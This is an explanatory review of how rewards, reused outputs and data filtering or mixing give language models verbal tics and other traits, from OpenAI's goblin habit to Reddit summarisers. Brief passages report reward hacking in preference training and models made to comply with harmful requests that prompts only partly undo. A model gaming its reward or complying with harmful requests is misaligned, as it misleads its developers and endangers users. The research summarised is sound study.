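These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so the habit didn't depend on a user choosing that personality. This doesn't show whether the reward or the reused answers had more effect, since both may have influenced GPT-5.5's training.

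OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. It begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex's files on the code-sharing site GitHub. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

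An instruction like this leaves the trained habit in place, and the model may only partly override it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to accept harmful requests, which it then did every time. A prompt telling it to refuse reduced acceptance to 26.2%, whereas the model had accepted none before the training. Something similar may have happened with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Hillebrandt writes in *WaClaude* that it kept overusing "genuinely" and "honestly" after Anthropic added an instruction against them, though this is a forum post based on quick tests.

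### Goblins in two small models

Zhao and colleagues also recreated the goblin habit under controlled conditions. They gave a model the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, had it answer 10,000 varied requests, and kept the answers that included one. They then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers. Each copy was trained on the same examples but with a different system prompt.

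The habit of mentioning goblins spread widely under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Qwen mentioned them in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts, and Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. The other prompts included the Codex instruction against mentioning creatures.

Prompts that gave the model a distinctive character had a very different effect. The table shows averages for three such prompts, with and without an earlier round of goblin training that used no system prompt.

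| Goblin training | Mentions under the character prompts | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With character prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with character prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row fits poorly with the simplest version of OpenAI's account. Training under a character prompt hardly spread the habit, even when that prompt was the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. The training method might explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples, whereas OpenAI used a reward.

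Training history could also explain the spread. Once a model had learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, further training under a character prompt raised mentions elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits the feedback loop, in which reused answers first make goblins part of the model's ordinary style and later personality training makes them more common everywhere. However, the rate had already reached about two thirds of its final level after the first round of training.

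Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its answers under every prompt. Training under a prompt that leaves this character mostly unchanged alters something all the prompts share, so the new habit spreads. To measure how far a prompt moves the model from its default, they calculated

d = 1 − cos(μ₁, μ₀)

Here μ₁ is the model's average internal activity with the prompt, and μ₀ is the average without one. The distance is 0 if the two point in the same direction, and it is averaged over several middle layers.

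Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, greater distance from the model's default went with less spreading. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers then reduced this distance by training a model to respond to the playful prompt as it would with no prompt. When they trained it to mention goblins under that prompt, the habit spread only slightly more. The gap between mentions under the training prompt and elsewhere fell from 61.9 points to 51.3. For a different habit, agreeing with users' wrong answers, the gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Distance from the default therefore seems to matter, but it doesn't explain most of why goblin mentions stayed mostly confined to the training prompt.

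Replay was much better at confining goblin mentions to the training prompt. This method mixed in answers that the model had written before goblin training, with no system prompt. For models trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt, replay cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.0% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 5.4% for Llama. Both models still mentioned goblins under the training prompt.

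### From chat to summaries

A summariser could acquire a verbal habit in the same way. If a developer rewards lively summaries for one product and reuses them to train a general model, that model may use similar wording when it summarises company reports. Cleaning the original Reddit posts would not prevent this, because the unwanted words would come from the generated summaries. The teacher-trained summariser that kept writing "The article discusses" also learned its template from generated text, although nobody had set out to reward a playful style.

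The size of the effect in summarisers is harder to estimate. OpenAI reports no separate figures for summaries. A summariser has to follow a source text and usually has less space for a goblin metaphor than a chatbot explaining a contract. Its reward would also normally favour accuracy and coverage over playfulness, though Stiennon's smaller reward model shows that such a reward can have unintended preferences.

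An odd word such as "goblin" is easy to check against the source text. Bogdanovici argues in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* that OpenAI caught this habit because the word was funny and easy to search for, and that sentence structures or styles of argument may have spread unnoticed. This is speculation about ChatGPT, but other models have developed such habits during reward training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model for counselling-style replies that began restating people's messages in denser language and inserting asides between dashes. The training system added penalties for these habits at steps 117 and 152.

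### Other tics in 2026

Users have reported verbal tics in several later models. *Confluence for 8.16.26* (2026) calls "load-bearing", applied to anything important, the "flagship tic" of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The newsletter is a weak source for how often the phrase occurs, because Claude itself compiled the list of examples.

Gruber (2026) points to Louis Abraham's analysis of a larger dataset of GitHub pull request descriptions, in which programmers explain proposed changes to code. Abraham sorted the descriptions into eight groups by vocabulary alone. One group, which Gruber links to Claude, grew from 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by mid-2026. Much of that growth may come from more programmers using Claude, so it doesn't show that Claude's own writing became more repetitive.

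Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026. They cited complaints about recurring vocabulary and strained metaphors in Grok 4.7, and about coined expressions in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed stock terms or jargon in their newer models, and some users found the writing clearer. Comparable measurements of the newest models were still scarce.

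The review proposes counting how many answers contain a phrase and how many use it unnecessarily. The second count needs a human or another judge who can see the context.

The causes of most of these tics are less clear than in the goblin case. In *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, Juzek and Ward studied 21 words that had become suspiciously common in scientific abstracts and found no evidence that training data caused their overuse. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward's comparison of models suggested that preference training was the cause, but did not settle the question.

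Some habits are also too widespread to be explained by one company's reward. *Antislop* (2025) compared the writing of 67 models with human writing and found that 98.5% of the models had "flickered" among their 120 most overused words. This could be because the models learned from similar training data or from one another's output.

Reward training doesn't always increase repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), one method raised a small model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, while another, which compared answers in pairs and trained the model in stages, produced a score of 7.52.

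## Choosing which community posts to train on

After the goblin incident, OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data. For its earlier Reddit summarisers, it had filtered by forum, keeping 29 subreddits that the general public could understand. A developer can also filter individual posts, but a program has to use something it can measure, such as votes, length or the word "I". These measures only roughly indicate which posts use platform language, and filtering by them also removes text that a summariser could learn from.

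### LIMA's rules for forum answers

The clearest published filter against platform language was built for a chat model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on only 1,000 examples. They suspected that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set of examples in the right style should be enough, so the team looked for varied questions with answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant.

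Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The team took the top answer to a question if its score was at least 10, then removed answers that:

- had fewer than 1,200 or more than 4,096 characters
- used the first person ("I" or "my")
- referred to other answers or to the site ("as mentioned", "stack exchange")

They also deleted links and images from the answers they kept. The rules about the first person and the site directly target platform language. Someone answering on a forum can describe their own experience and point to the reply above, but a chatbot has no such experience and no reply above to point to.

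The team chose Reddit examples by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than serious ones. They took 150 pieces of creative writing from r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories from a suggested premise. They took only questions from r/AskReddit, for testing, because they considered the top answers unreliable.

The team edited text from 200 articles on wikiHow, a site of how-to guides, instead of discarding it. Many of the articles began with "This article", which the team changed to "The following answer", so these articles still shared a stock opening.

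To test the Stack Exchange filters, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. Each copy answered every test question five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The copy trained on filtered answers scored about 0.5 points higher.

This is a sizeable gain, but the team applied the score, length and style rules together, so it's unclear which rule was responsible. Length could explain much of it, because the filter removed every short answer and language models used as judges tend to prefer longer text. The team also didn't count uses of "I" or references to the site in the models' answers, so the test doesn't show whether the filter reduced platform language. Training more copies, each with one rule left out, would help to answer both questions.

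At least one of the LIMA answers printed in the paper still sounds like a forum post. The reply to a user who asks about drugging a neighbour's barking dog includes a claim to have quietened dogs with an allergy medicine before. The team excluded first-person answers only from the Stack Exchange data, so the model could have learned to write this way from other fine-tuning examples or from pre-training.

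Another of the team's experiments suggests that developers can discard a lot of fine-tuning data without much loss. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades. Variety seemed to matter more. A model trained on Stack Exchange did better than one trained on the same number of wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions, although the two sites differ in other ways too. A filter for TL;DRs could therefore do harm if it left only one kind of post.

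### Popular posts and "brain rot"

Votes are a convenient filter because users have already rated the posts, but they also upvote posts for being short, funny or provocative. Parker and colleagues required a score above 1, and OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from highly ranked Reddit posts.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how such posts affect a model. They started with 1 million public Twitter/X posts and defined "junk" in two ways.

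| Definition | Junk | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Under 30 tokens, with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total | Over 100 tokens, with none |
| Content | Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk, for features such as clickbait, conspiracy theories or empty boasting | Posts that it classed as high quality |

GPT-4o-mini's labels matched human labels 76% of the time. The junk and control sets each contained about 1.22 million tokens, so the amount of text shouldn't explain any difference between the resulting models.

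The researchers used four models that could already follow instructions: Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen3 4B. They trained each model to predict the next word in mixtures of junk and control posts, then briefly trained it on instructions. The table shows Llama's results for the engagement definition. Llama was asked to reason step by step on the science questions and to find information in about 4,000 tokens of text on the long-text tasks. Lower scores are better for the two measures on the right.

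| Junk share | Science questions | Long-text tasks | Compliance with harmful requests | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| No Twitter/X training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |

A 20% share of junk made almost no difference, but larger shares increasingly harmed reasoning and long-text performance. Junk defined by content was less harmful. Llama's science score was still 77.6 at 80% junk and fell to 67.7 only when all the posts were junk.

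The psychopathy score comes from a personality test in which the model chooses how to respond to everyday situations. It is the study's most striking result, but also one of its least consistent. Even the control posts raised Llama's score from 2.2 to 39.7. The other three models scored higher with all junk than with all control posts, at 1.1 against 0.3, 12.2 against 4.4, and 2.1 against 0.8. The reasoning results were more consistent. Those three models scored 4 to 7 points lower on the science questions with junk than with control posts.

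The engagement definition combines popularity and length, so Xing and colleagues also tested each on its own. On the science questions, choosing posts by popularity alone produced a gap of 16.6 points between junk and control, compared with 10.0 for length alone. On the long-text tasks, length mattered slightly more, with a gap of 16.9 points against 13.7 for popularity. Popularity therefore seems to do some harm that shortness doesn't explain. But a threshold of 500 interactions selects the top 3% of posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about a mild filter such as Parker's.

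### From short posts to short answers

The study measured some platform language in the training posts, but none in the models' output. First-person singular pronouns were about four times as common in the short, popular posts as in the long, ignored ones, and anger was about five times as common. Posts that GPT-4o-mini classed as junk had about twice as many attention-seeking features, such as hashtags, exclamation marks and words in capitals. A developer who chose short, popular posts would therefore get more of the first-person voice that LIMA's filter removes.

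The habit of writing briefly probably did carry over from the posts. The model trained on short, popular posts gave no reasoning in 75% of its wrong answers to science questions, compared with 30% for a model trained on posts selected only for being short. The researchers describe this as cognitive decline, but part of it may be a change in style, since a model that has learned to write short posts may also write short answers.

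They tested this possibility by having the damaged model revise its answers. The error rate rose when the model used its own criticism. After six rounds of criticism from GPT-4o-mini, the amount of skipped reasoning returned to about its original level, but GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors, so its help went beyond style.

Further training repaired only some of the damage. The researchers increased the instruction training from 5,000 examples to 50,000, or 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The best repaired models still fell 17.3 points short of the original on the science questions and 9 points short on the long-text tasks. More training on clean web text or on the control posts helped less. This is a good reason to filter posts before training instead of relying on repairing the model later.

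The damage from training on junk posts depends on the training settings. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the gap on the long-text tasks between a model trained only on junk posts and one trained only on control posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3, although the model also learned less from the posts.

Llama scored 66.8 on the science questions after training on randomly chosen Twitter/X posts and 66.6 after training on clean web text. Both are well below its original 77.2, so some of the loss came from further training itself. On the long-text tasks, however, it scored 90.3 after training on clean web text and only 76.4 after training on random posts, so Twitter/X text seems to harm performance there even when posts aren't selected for popularity.

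Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The researchers limit their conclusions to Twitter/X and note that Reddit has longer discussions organised by topic. Their models also learned to continue isolated posts, whereas a summariser learns to turn a post into a summary. Their results are a reason to be suspicious of a high vote threshold on Reddit, but don't show that it would damage a summariser.

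### What a vote count measures

A developer who does use votes has to decide how to compare forums of different sizes. A score of 10 might be ordinary in a subreddit with millions of members and exceptional in one for a rare disease. *AraEngage* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Among Arabic news posts on Facebook, long posts had the most interactions on average, but a model that predicted interactions relative to a page's follower count favoured short ones. One possible reason is that larger pages publish longer posts.

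When choosing TL;DRs to train on, one could keep the highest-scoring half from each subreddit instead of setting a single score threshold for all of Reddit. This would keep small specialist forums represented, but it would still favour jokes in subreddits where users like them.

*AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) suggests that filtering newer posts by popularity could favour those written by chatbots. A summariser trained on these posts might then learn chatbots' stock phrases as well as Reddit's, though nobody has tested this.

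### Quality and toxicity filters

Many developers instead filter by content, using a classifier to score each document. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested two common kinds of filter. The quality filter kept text that resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The toxicity filter removed text that a classifier marked as likely to be profane, insulting or threatening. The researchers pre-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the filtered data, then fine-tuned them on the same tasks.

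| Text removed before pre-training | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Worse | Less often | Mostly worse |
| Low quality | Better | More often | Mostly better |

Removing low-quality text made the models more likely to produce toxic text. This could be partly because the classifier rates books highly, and books contain more profanity and sexual content than most other sources. But removing the highest-quality text also increased toxic output, so books can't be the whole explanation. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score does not capture enough about a text.

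At its strictest setting, the toxicity filter removed 39% of the data and lowered average question-answering performance by 2.7%. The researchers suggest that the drop might come from having less data, but a quality filter that removed 27% of the data raised performance by 1.2%, so the kind of text removed also matters. Removing the least toxic documents instead worked best for recognising toxic text.

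A general summariser also has to recognise language that it shouldn't use. If a post ends with "edit: thank you for the gold", a good summary leaves this out, but a model trained on few such notes might treat them as content. By analogy with the toxicity results, removing all forum language from pre-training could make a model worse at summarising forum posts, though Longpre and colleagues didn't test this.

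Quality filters can also remove the specialised text a developer most wants. The classifier gave low scores to medical papers, code and academic writing. Even so, filtering general web text for quality improved answers to biomedical questions by up to 6.1%, more than it improved answers to questions about Wikipedia or web pages. Developers can't easily predict from a classifier's scores which subjects will benefit, so they have to test the finished model.

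Quality filters can also favour some groups' writing over others'. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research on the kind of quality filter described for GPT-3, which found that its scores were more closely associated with wealthier US postal areas than with factual accuracy or literary acclaim. A filter that removes "slang" from TL;DRs could similarly remove posts by people who write in a dialect, even if their summaries are excellent.

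### Why toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the argument against filtering. They pre-trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried to make each version less toxic.

Their main method was steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers first find a direction in that activity that separates toxic text from other text, then push the activity the other way. If the model's direction for toxicity overlaps with its direction for something useful, steering damages both. The researchers measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

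Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is the direction for one feature, such as toxicity, and each vⱼ is the direction for another, all scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical terms. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also moves it 0.8 units away from medical terms. If the overlap is 0.2, the same push moves it only 0.2 units, so the model can become less toxic with less damage to its medical vocabulary.

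Li and colleagues suggest that rare features get more entangled directions because models have too few dimensions to keep all features separate. They tested the idea on a tiny model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn. When some patterns were rare in training, their directions overlapped more with those of other patterns. Adding examples of the rare patterns reduced the overlap to about the average.

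Simple classifiers trained to recognise toxic text from Olmo-1B's internal activity were, on average, about one percentage point more accurate when 4chan made up 25% of the model's training data than when the model was trained on clean data alone. The difference was larger among the most accurate classifiers, which is where steering is applied.

The table compares the version trained only on clean data with the version trained with 10% 4chan text. The two toxicity scores come from different sets of prompts. Prediction error on ordinary web text shows how much general ability the model has lost. Lower numbers are better throughout.

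| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

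Without steering, the 4chan-trained version was more toxic than the clean one. But on the ToxiGen prompts, the 4chan-trained version with weak steering was less toxic than the clean version with strong steering, and its prediction error rose much less. The advantage was smaller on RealToxicityPrompts, where the 4chan-trained version with medium steering and the clean version with strong steering had almost the same toxicity and error. Strong steering raised the error more in the 4chan-trained version than in the clean one, so the benefit isn't automatic.

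After preference training with DPO, toxicity on the ToxiGen prompts was also lower for the version with 10% 4chan text (27.45) than for the clean version (38.86). With steering, toxicity began to rise again when the 4chan share went above 10%, though the best share could differ for a larger model.

Filtering seems to work better for some purposes than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it effective against some undesired capabilities, but warns about cost, filtering errors and harm to data quality. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats kept models ignorant of the subject even after attempts to retrain them. It also discusses why filtering has been less successful against toxicity, including the suggestion that a model has to understand toxic language to avoid it. Platform language is probably more like toxicity in this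 respect, because a model can avoid a forum's style without being ignorant of the forum.

The experiments by Longpre and Li are about pre-training, whereas LIMA's filter is for fine-tuning, which makes them easier to reconcile. A developer can include plenty of forum text in pre-training, so that the model learns forum language, and still remove that language from the reference summaries it later learns to imitate. Nobody has tested this combination on a summariser, but it seems a better starting point than filtering both stages equally.

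### Editing instead of deleting

Deleting a whole example because of one phrase wastes the rest of it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead used a language model to rewrite harmful text, explaining its risks and adding context, and produced more than 100 billion tokens of training text this way. For TL;DRs, a model could rewrite a first-person summary in the third person, although it might add its own stock phrases, like the teacher that kept writing "The article discusses".

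Another approach keeps the text but changes what the model learns from it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates which tokens in the training data contribute to toxic output and reduces their influence during training. This cut toxicity up to tenfold compared with a model trained without the method. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens to remove dangerous capabilities, and suggests that similar filtering could shape a model's character.

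A developer could apply this to "any advice?" by not training the model to produce those words. But if the phrase comes at the end of a summary and the end-of-summary token still follows it, the model is never trained to stop before the phrase. Deleting the phrase from the reference summary avoids this problem.

Any automatic editor also needs realistic examples of what it should remove. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compared models trained to remove insults. Those trained on insults invented by language models did worse than the one trained on human data, because the invented insults were less varied than the 390 different ones in the human data. An editor for Reddit slang would probably have the same problem if a chatbot wrote its examples, so it makes sense to keep some rejected posts for training the editor.

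### A filter for TL;DRs

A developer could adapt these ideas into a filter that removes a TL;DR if it uses the first person, asks the reader a question, refers to the site, contains profanity, or comes from a post with a score below 10. Each invented summary below breaks exactly one of these five rules, and only the last comes from a post that scored below 10.

| Invented summary | Rule that removes it | What the model loses | Possible edit |
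|---|---|---|---|
| "I sold my car to pay for a course that the college then cancelled." | First person | A clear account of an event and its consequence | Change "I sold my car" to "The writer sold a car" |
| "Landlord kept the deposit despite dated photos of a clean flat. Is small claims court worth it?" | Question to the reader | The reason for the post | End with "The writer asks whether to go to small claims court." |
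| "Edit: the bank has refunded the duplicate payment and apologised." | Reference to the site | How the story ended | Delete "Edit:" |
| "The clinic's damn billing system charged one patient three times for the same scan." | Profanity | A specific error in a medical setting | Delete "damn" |
| "A faulty £12 sensor causes the false brake warnings, and replacing it fixes them." | Low score | A plain summary with no forum language at all | Keep it, and compare scores within each subreddit |

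The filter also lets some platform language through. The TL;DR that ended "Feel horrible guilt and FOMO" drops the "I" from that sentence, so it would pass the first-person rule if the rest of it also left out "I" and "my". Finding such cases requires a person or a classifier that takes the sentence's meaning into account. The suggested edits also risk teaching the model a new stock phrase, "The writer", if they add it to thousands of summaries.

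The formula for mixed training sets can show how much the choice between deleting and editing matters. The earlier example has 9,000 forum summaries and 1,000 report summaries, and 30% of the forum summaries end with "any advice?". The developer trains a classifier to flag summaries that ask for advice. It catches 80% of these requests but wrongly flags 540 harmless summaries, such as "She lost the case because of her lawyer's advice." The new text to summarise is again four times as likely under the report source as under the forum source.

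| What the developer does | Forum summaries left | Still ending with "any advice?" | Chance of the phrase in the new summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,000 | 2,700 (30%) | 21% |
| Deletes every flagged summary | 6,300 | 540 (8.6%) | 5.2% |
| Cuts the closing request from flagged summaries | 9,000 | 540 (6%) | 4.2% |

Editing the summaries works better than deleting them because the corrected versions stay in the training set as examples of how to finish without the request. It also leaves the lawyer's summary unchanged, since that has no closing request to cut. Deletion helps a little by reducing the forum's share of the mixture, and it is the better choice for a TL;DR that is only a joke or an insult, where an edit would leave no summary to learn from.

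## Adding general text to specialised training data

A developer can also add text from other sources without filtering or editing the forum posts. According to the mixture formula, a smaller forum share makes "any advice?" less likely at the end of a report summary. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, adding news to Reddit training raised one model's win rate on news by 21 points. But the model also picks up patterns from the added text, which can interfere with what it learns from the specialised posts.

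### One summariser for six kinds of text

Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-domain Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice*, compared summarisers trained on a single dataset with summarisers trained on a mixture. They fine-tuned BART, T5 and Pegasus separately on six datasets, including CNN/Daily Mail and Kim's Reddit stories of blunders. They also fine-tuned each model on a balanced mixture of about 17,500 examples from each dataset, or 105,000 in all. The size of the smallest dataset limited how many examples they could take from each.

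BART did best. The table shows its ROUGE-2 scores.

| Test text | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the mixture | Trained on news | Trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 15.9 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 18.2 | 15.9 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| US bills | 29.7 | 29.7 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| US government reports | 15.9 | 11.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| News | 15.5 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.3 |
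| Reddit stories | 8.6 | 8.1 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Average | 17.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The mixed model came within 1.6 points of six separate specialists. It also scored twice as high as the news model, which was trained on nearly three times as many examples. Summary length probably explains some of the Reddit model's poor results, since human summaries average 23 words for the Reddit stories and 542 for the government reports.

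However, the comparison favours the mixed model, because all the test texts came from datasets it had trained on, while five of the six kinds of text were unfamiliar to each of the news and Reddit models. Demeter and colleagues did not test the mixed model on a seventh kind. Their result therefore shows that one model can handle six familiar kinds of text, but not whether it can handle unfamiliar ones, as a general summariser must.

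Three of the researchers also rated BART's summaries of 60 texts, ten from each dataset. The first three ratings below use a scale of 1 to 5.

| Rating | Specialists | News model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 3.77 | 4.13 | 4.06 |
| Good information | 3.57 | 2.27 | 3.76 |
| Unnecessary information (lower is better) | 1.72 | 2.53 | 1.45 |
| Follows the rules of written English | 26% | 37% | 31% |

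The mixed model beat the specialists on all four measures, although the specialists had higher ROUGE scores. For 18 of the 60 texts, at least two raters found the mixed model's summary more informative than the human one, compared with 5 for the specialists and 3 for the news model. Eight of those 18 were news stories, for which the human summaries are highlights that are often teasers. The raters compared each summary with the human one without reading the source, so they could have mistaken plausible but invented details for real information. The raters also disagreed on readability, with one giving the human summaries of scientific papers an average of 2.5 and the others giving 3.9 and 3.8.

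The last row of the table is evidence about style. Only the news dataset followed normal conventions for capital letters, spacing and spelling, because nobody had prepared the others for human readers. The models often copied each dataset's faults, even when trained on mixed data. One highly rated machine summary of a Reddit story begins "tossed my mom a popsicle, hit her in the face", with no capital letter and no "I". The mixed model seems to have learned several styles and used the one that suited the input. That works well on familiar text, but it is unclear which style the model would use for a company report.

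### Choosing the shares

Equal shares are simple, but they waste data from the larger sources and ignore how much the sources help one another. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, estimate better shares from small trial runs. They aim to reduce the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of examples it has not trained on. For each source i, they assume that

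Lᵢ = Cᵢ × (Nᵢ + kᵢ × Mᵢ^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of training tokens from source i, and Mᵢ is the number from all other sources. The term kᵢ × Mᵢ^αᵢ converts the other text into an equivalent amount of text from source i. Cᵢ and βᵢ describe how the loss falls as the sum of this amount and Nᵢ grows, and Eᵢ is the loss that remains however much data the model gets.

In an invented example for medical text, k is 10 and α is 0.8. A million tokens of general text then help as much as about 630,000 medical tokens. Each further token of general text helps less, so a second million adds the equivalent of only about 470,000 medical tokens.

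To estimate the constants, Li and colleagues first train on a small, equal sample of every source (660,000 tokens each in their main experiments). They then change one source at a time to a third, a half, two times and three times its original size. With three sources, this takes 13 training runs. Finally, a solver looks for the shares that minimise

Σᵢ γᵢ × Lᵢ

for the full training budget. The weight γᵢ says how much the developer cares about source i. For a general-purpose model, all the weights are equal.

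The team tested the method on mixtures of general instructions, maths and code, using four models and three budgets. For comparison, they trained models on 21 other mixtures spread across the possible shares. Models trained on the method's mixtures had a perplexity on average only 0.66% higher than that of the best of the 21. The best shares changed with the budget, so a developer can't safely copy them from a small project to a large one.

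To estimate the formula's constants for a source, the researchers use five trial runs in which the amount of text from the other sources stays the same. These runs can show how much that amount of other text is worth, but they can't separate k from α. Many pairs of values would fit equally well and lead to different recommended shares, so the method is best used to find good candidates for testing.

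In one case, Li and colleagues wanted a model that answered medical questions, so they counted only the medical loss. For a budget of 10 million tokens, their method gave a mixture of 67.7% general instructions and 32.3% medical data. That mixture did slightly better than medical data alone, with a perplexity of 5.42 against 5.48 and an accuracy of 76.8% against 76.4%. The margin is too small to show that the mixture is better, but surprisingly, replacing two thirds of the medical data with general instructions did no harm. The team reported no other mixtures for the medical case.

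The general examples in this case came from Alpaca-GPT4, a set of answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Training a summariser on such a mixture could replace some of its forum phrases with chatbot phrases, as happened with "The article discusses", and this change would not show up in the loss on medical answers.

Loss has the same weakness as ROUGE. If the developer measures loss on TL;DRs that end with "any advice?", the solver will tend to select the shares that best teach the model that phrase. The developer therefore needs to measure loss on summaries in the style they want.

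Lower loss also doesn't guarantee better results on a task. Li and colleagues reweighted Tulu 3, a public collection of training examples sorted by skill, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on six tests from 50.1 to 50.4. But the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 54.5 to 48.2, possibly because the new proportions required repeating a small set of examples many times. For another collection, Orca, the team treated each original dataset as a source, and lower loss brought no improvement on the tests. Orca is the closer parallel for summarisers because their developers usually sort data by website.

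Newer methods still have similar targets. *DomainPilot* (2026) fits a learning curve for each data source, then runs small experiments with data shares within 20% of those estimated from the curves. It improved a 1.7-billion-parameter model's benchmark results by up to 3.8% with no extra data.

### Help that runs one way

Adding a source of training data can make a model worse, even when the source is closely related to the task. *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026) studied this in 751 fine-tuning runs. The main experiments used 110 papers on how the brain controls movement. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into eight types of exercise, such as definitions, critiques of a study's methods, and "multi-hop" questions that require combining several facts.

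In each run, the researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among some of the types, and tested it on a type they had left out. They then fitted

accuracy = μ + Σₛ βₛ × zₛ + error

Here zₛ is 1 if the mixture includes type s and 0 if it doesn't, so βₛ estimates how much including that type helps or hurts. The chosen mixture includes every type with a positive β.

The effects often depended on direction. On Qwen3-32B, using definitions in place of an average type raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The most harmful type for multi-hop questions was critiques, which lowered accuracy by 9.7 points compared with an average type. Dropping the harmful types made a large difference:

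| Test | No fine-tuning | All seven other types | Selected types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions | 20% | 22% | 34% |
| Critiques | 7% | 8% | 16% |

Choosing the sources that most resemble the target text did 3 to 16 points worse on these two tests than choosing by measured effect. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't identify cases where one kind of text helps another but not the reverse. Which types a mixture contained explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures, while the number of types explained only 11%.

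Summarisers may show the same imbalance. In the earlier comparison of Reddit and news, a model trained only on news did well on Reddit posts, but one trained only on Reddit did poorly on news. *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* advises care when combining summarisation adapters from different fields.

Siboni and Rostami's method for measuring these effects takes fairly little compute, about 22 GPU-hours for 24 runs with a 32-billion-parameter model. The choice of mixture carried over well between model sizes, but the effects were different with a second collection of papers. Choosing types for one test also lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 2.4 points, which is a real drawback for a general summariser.

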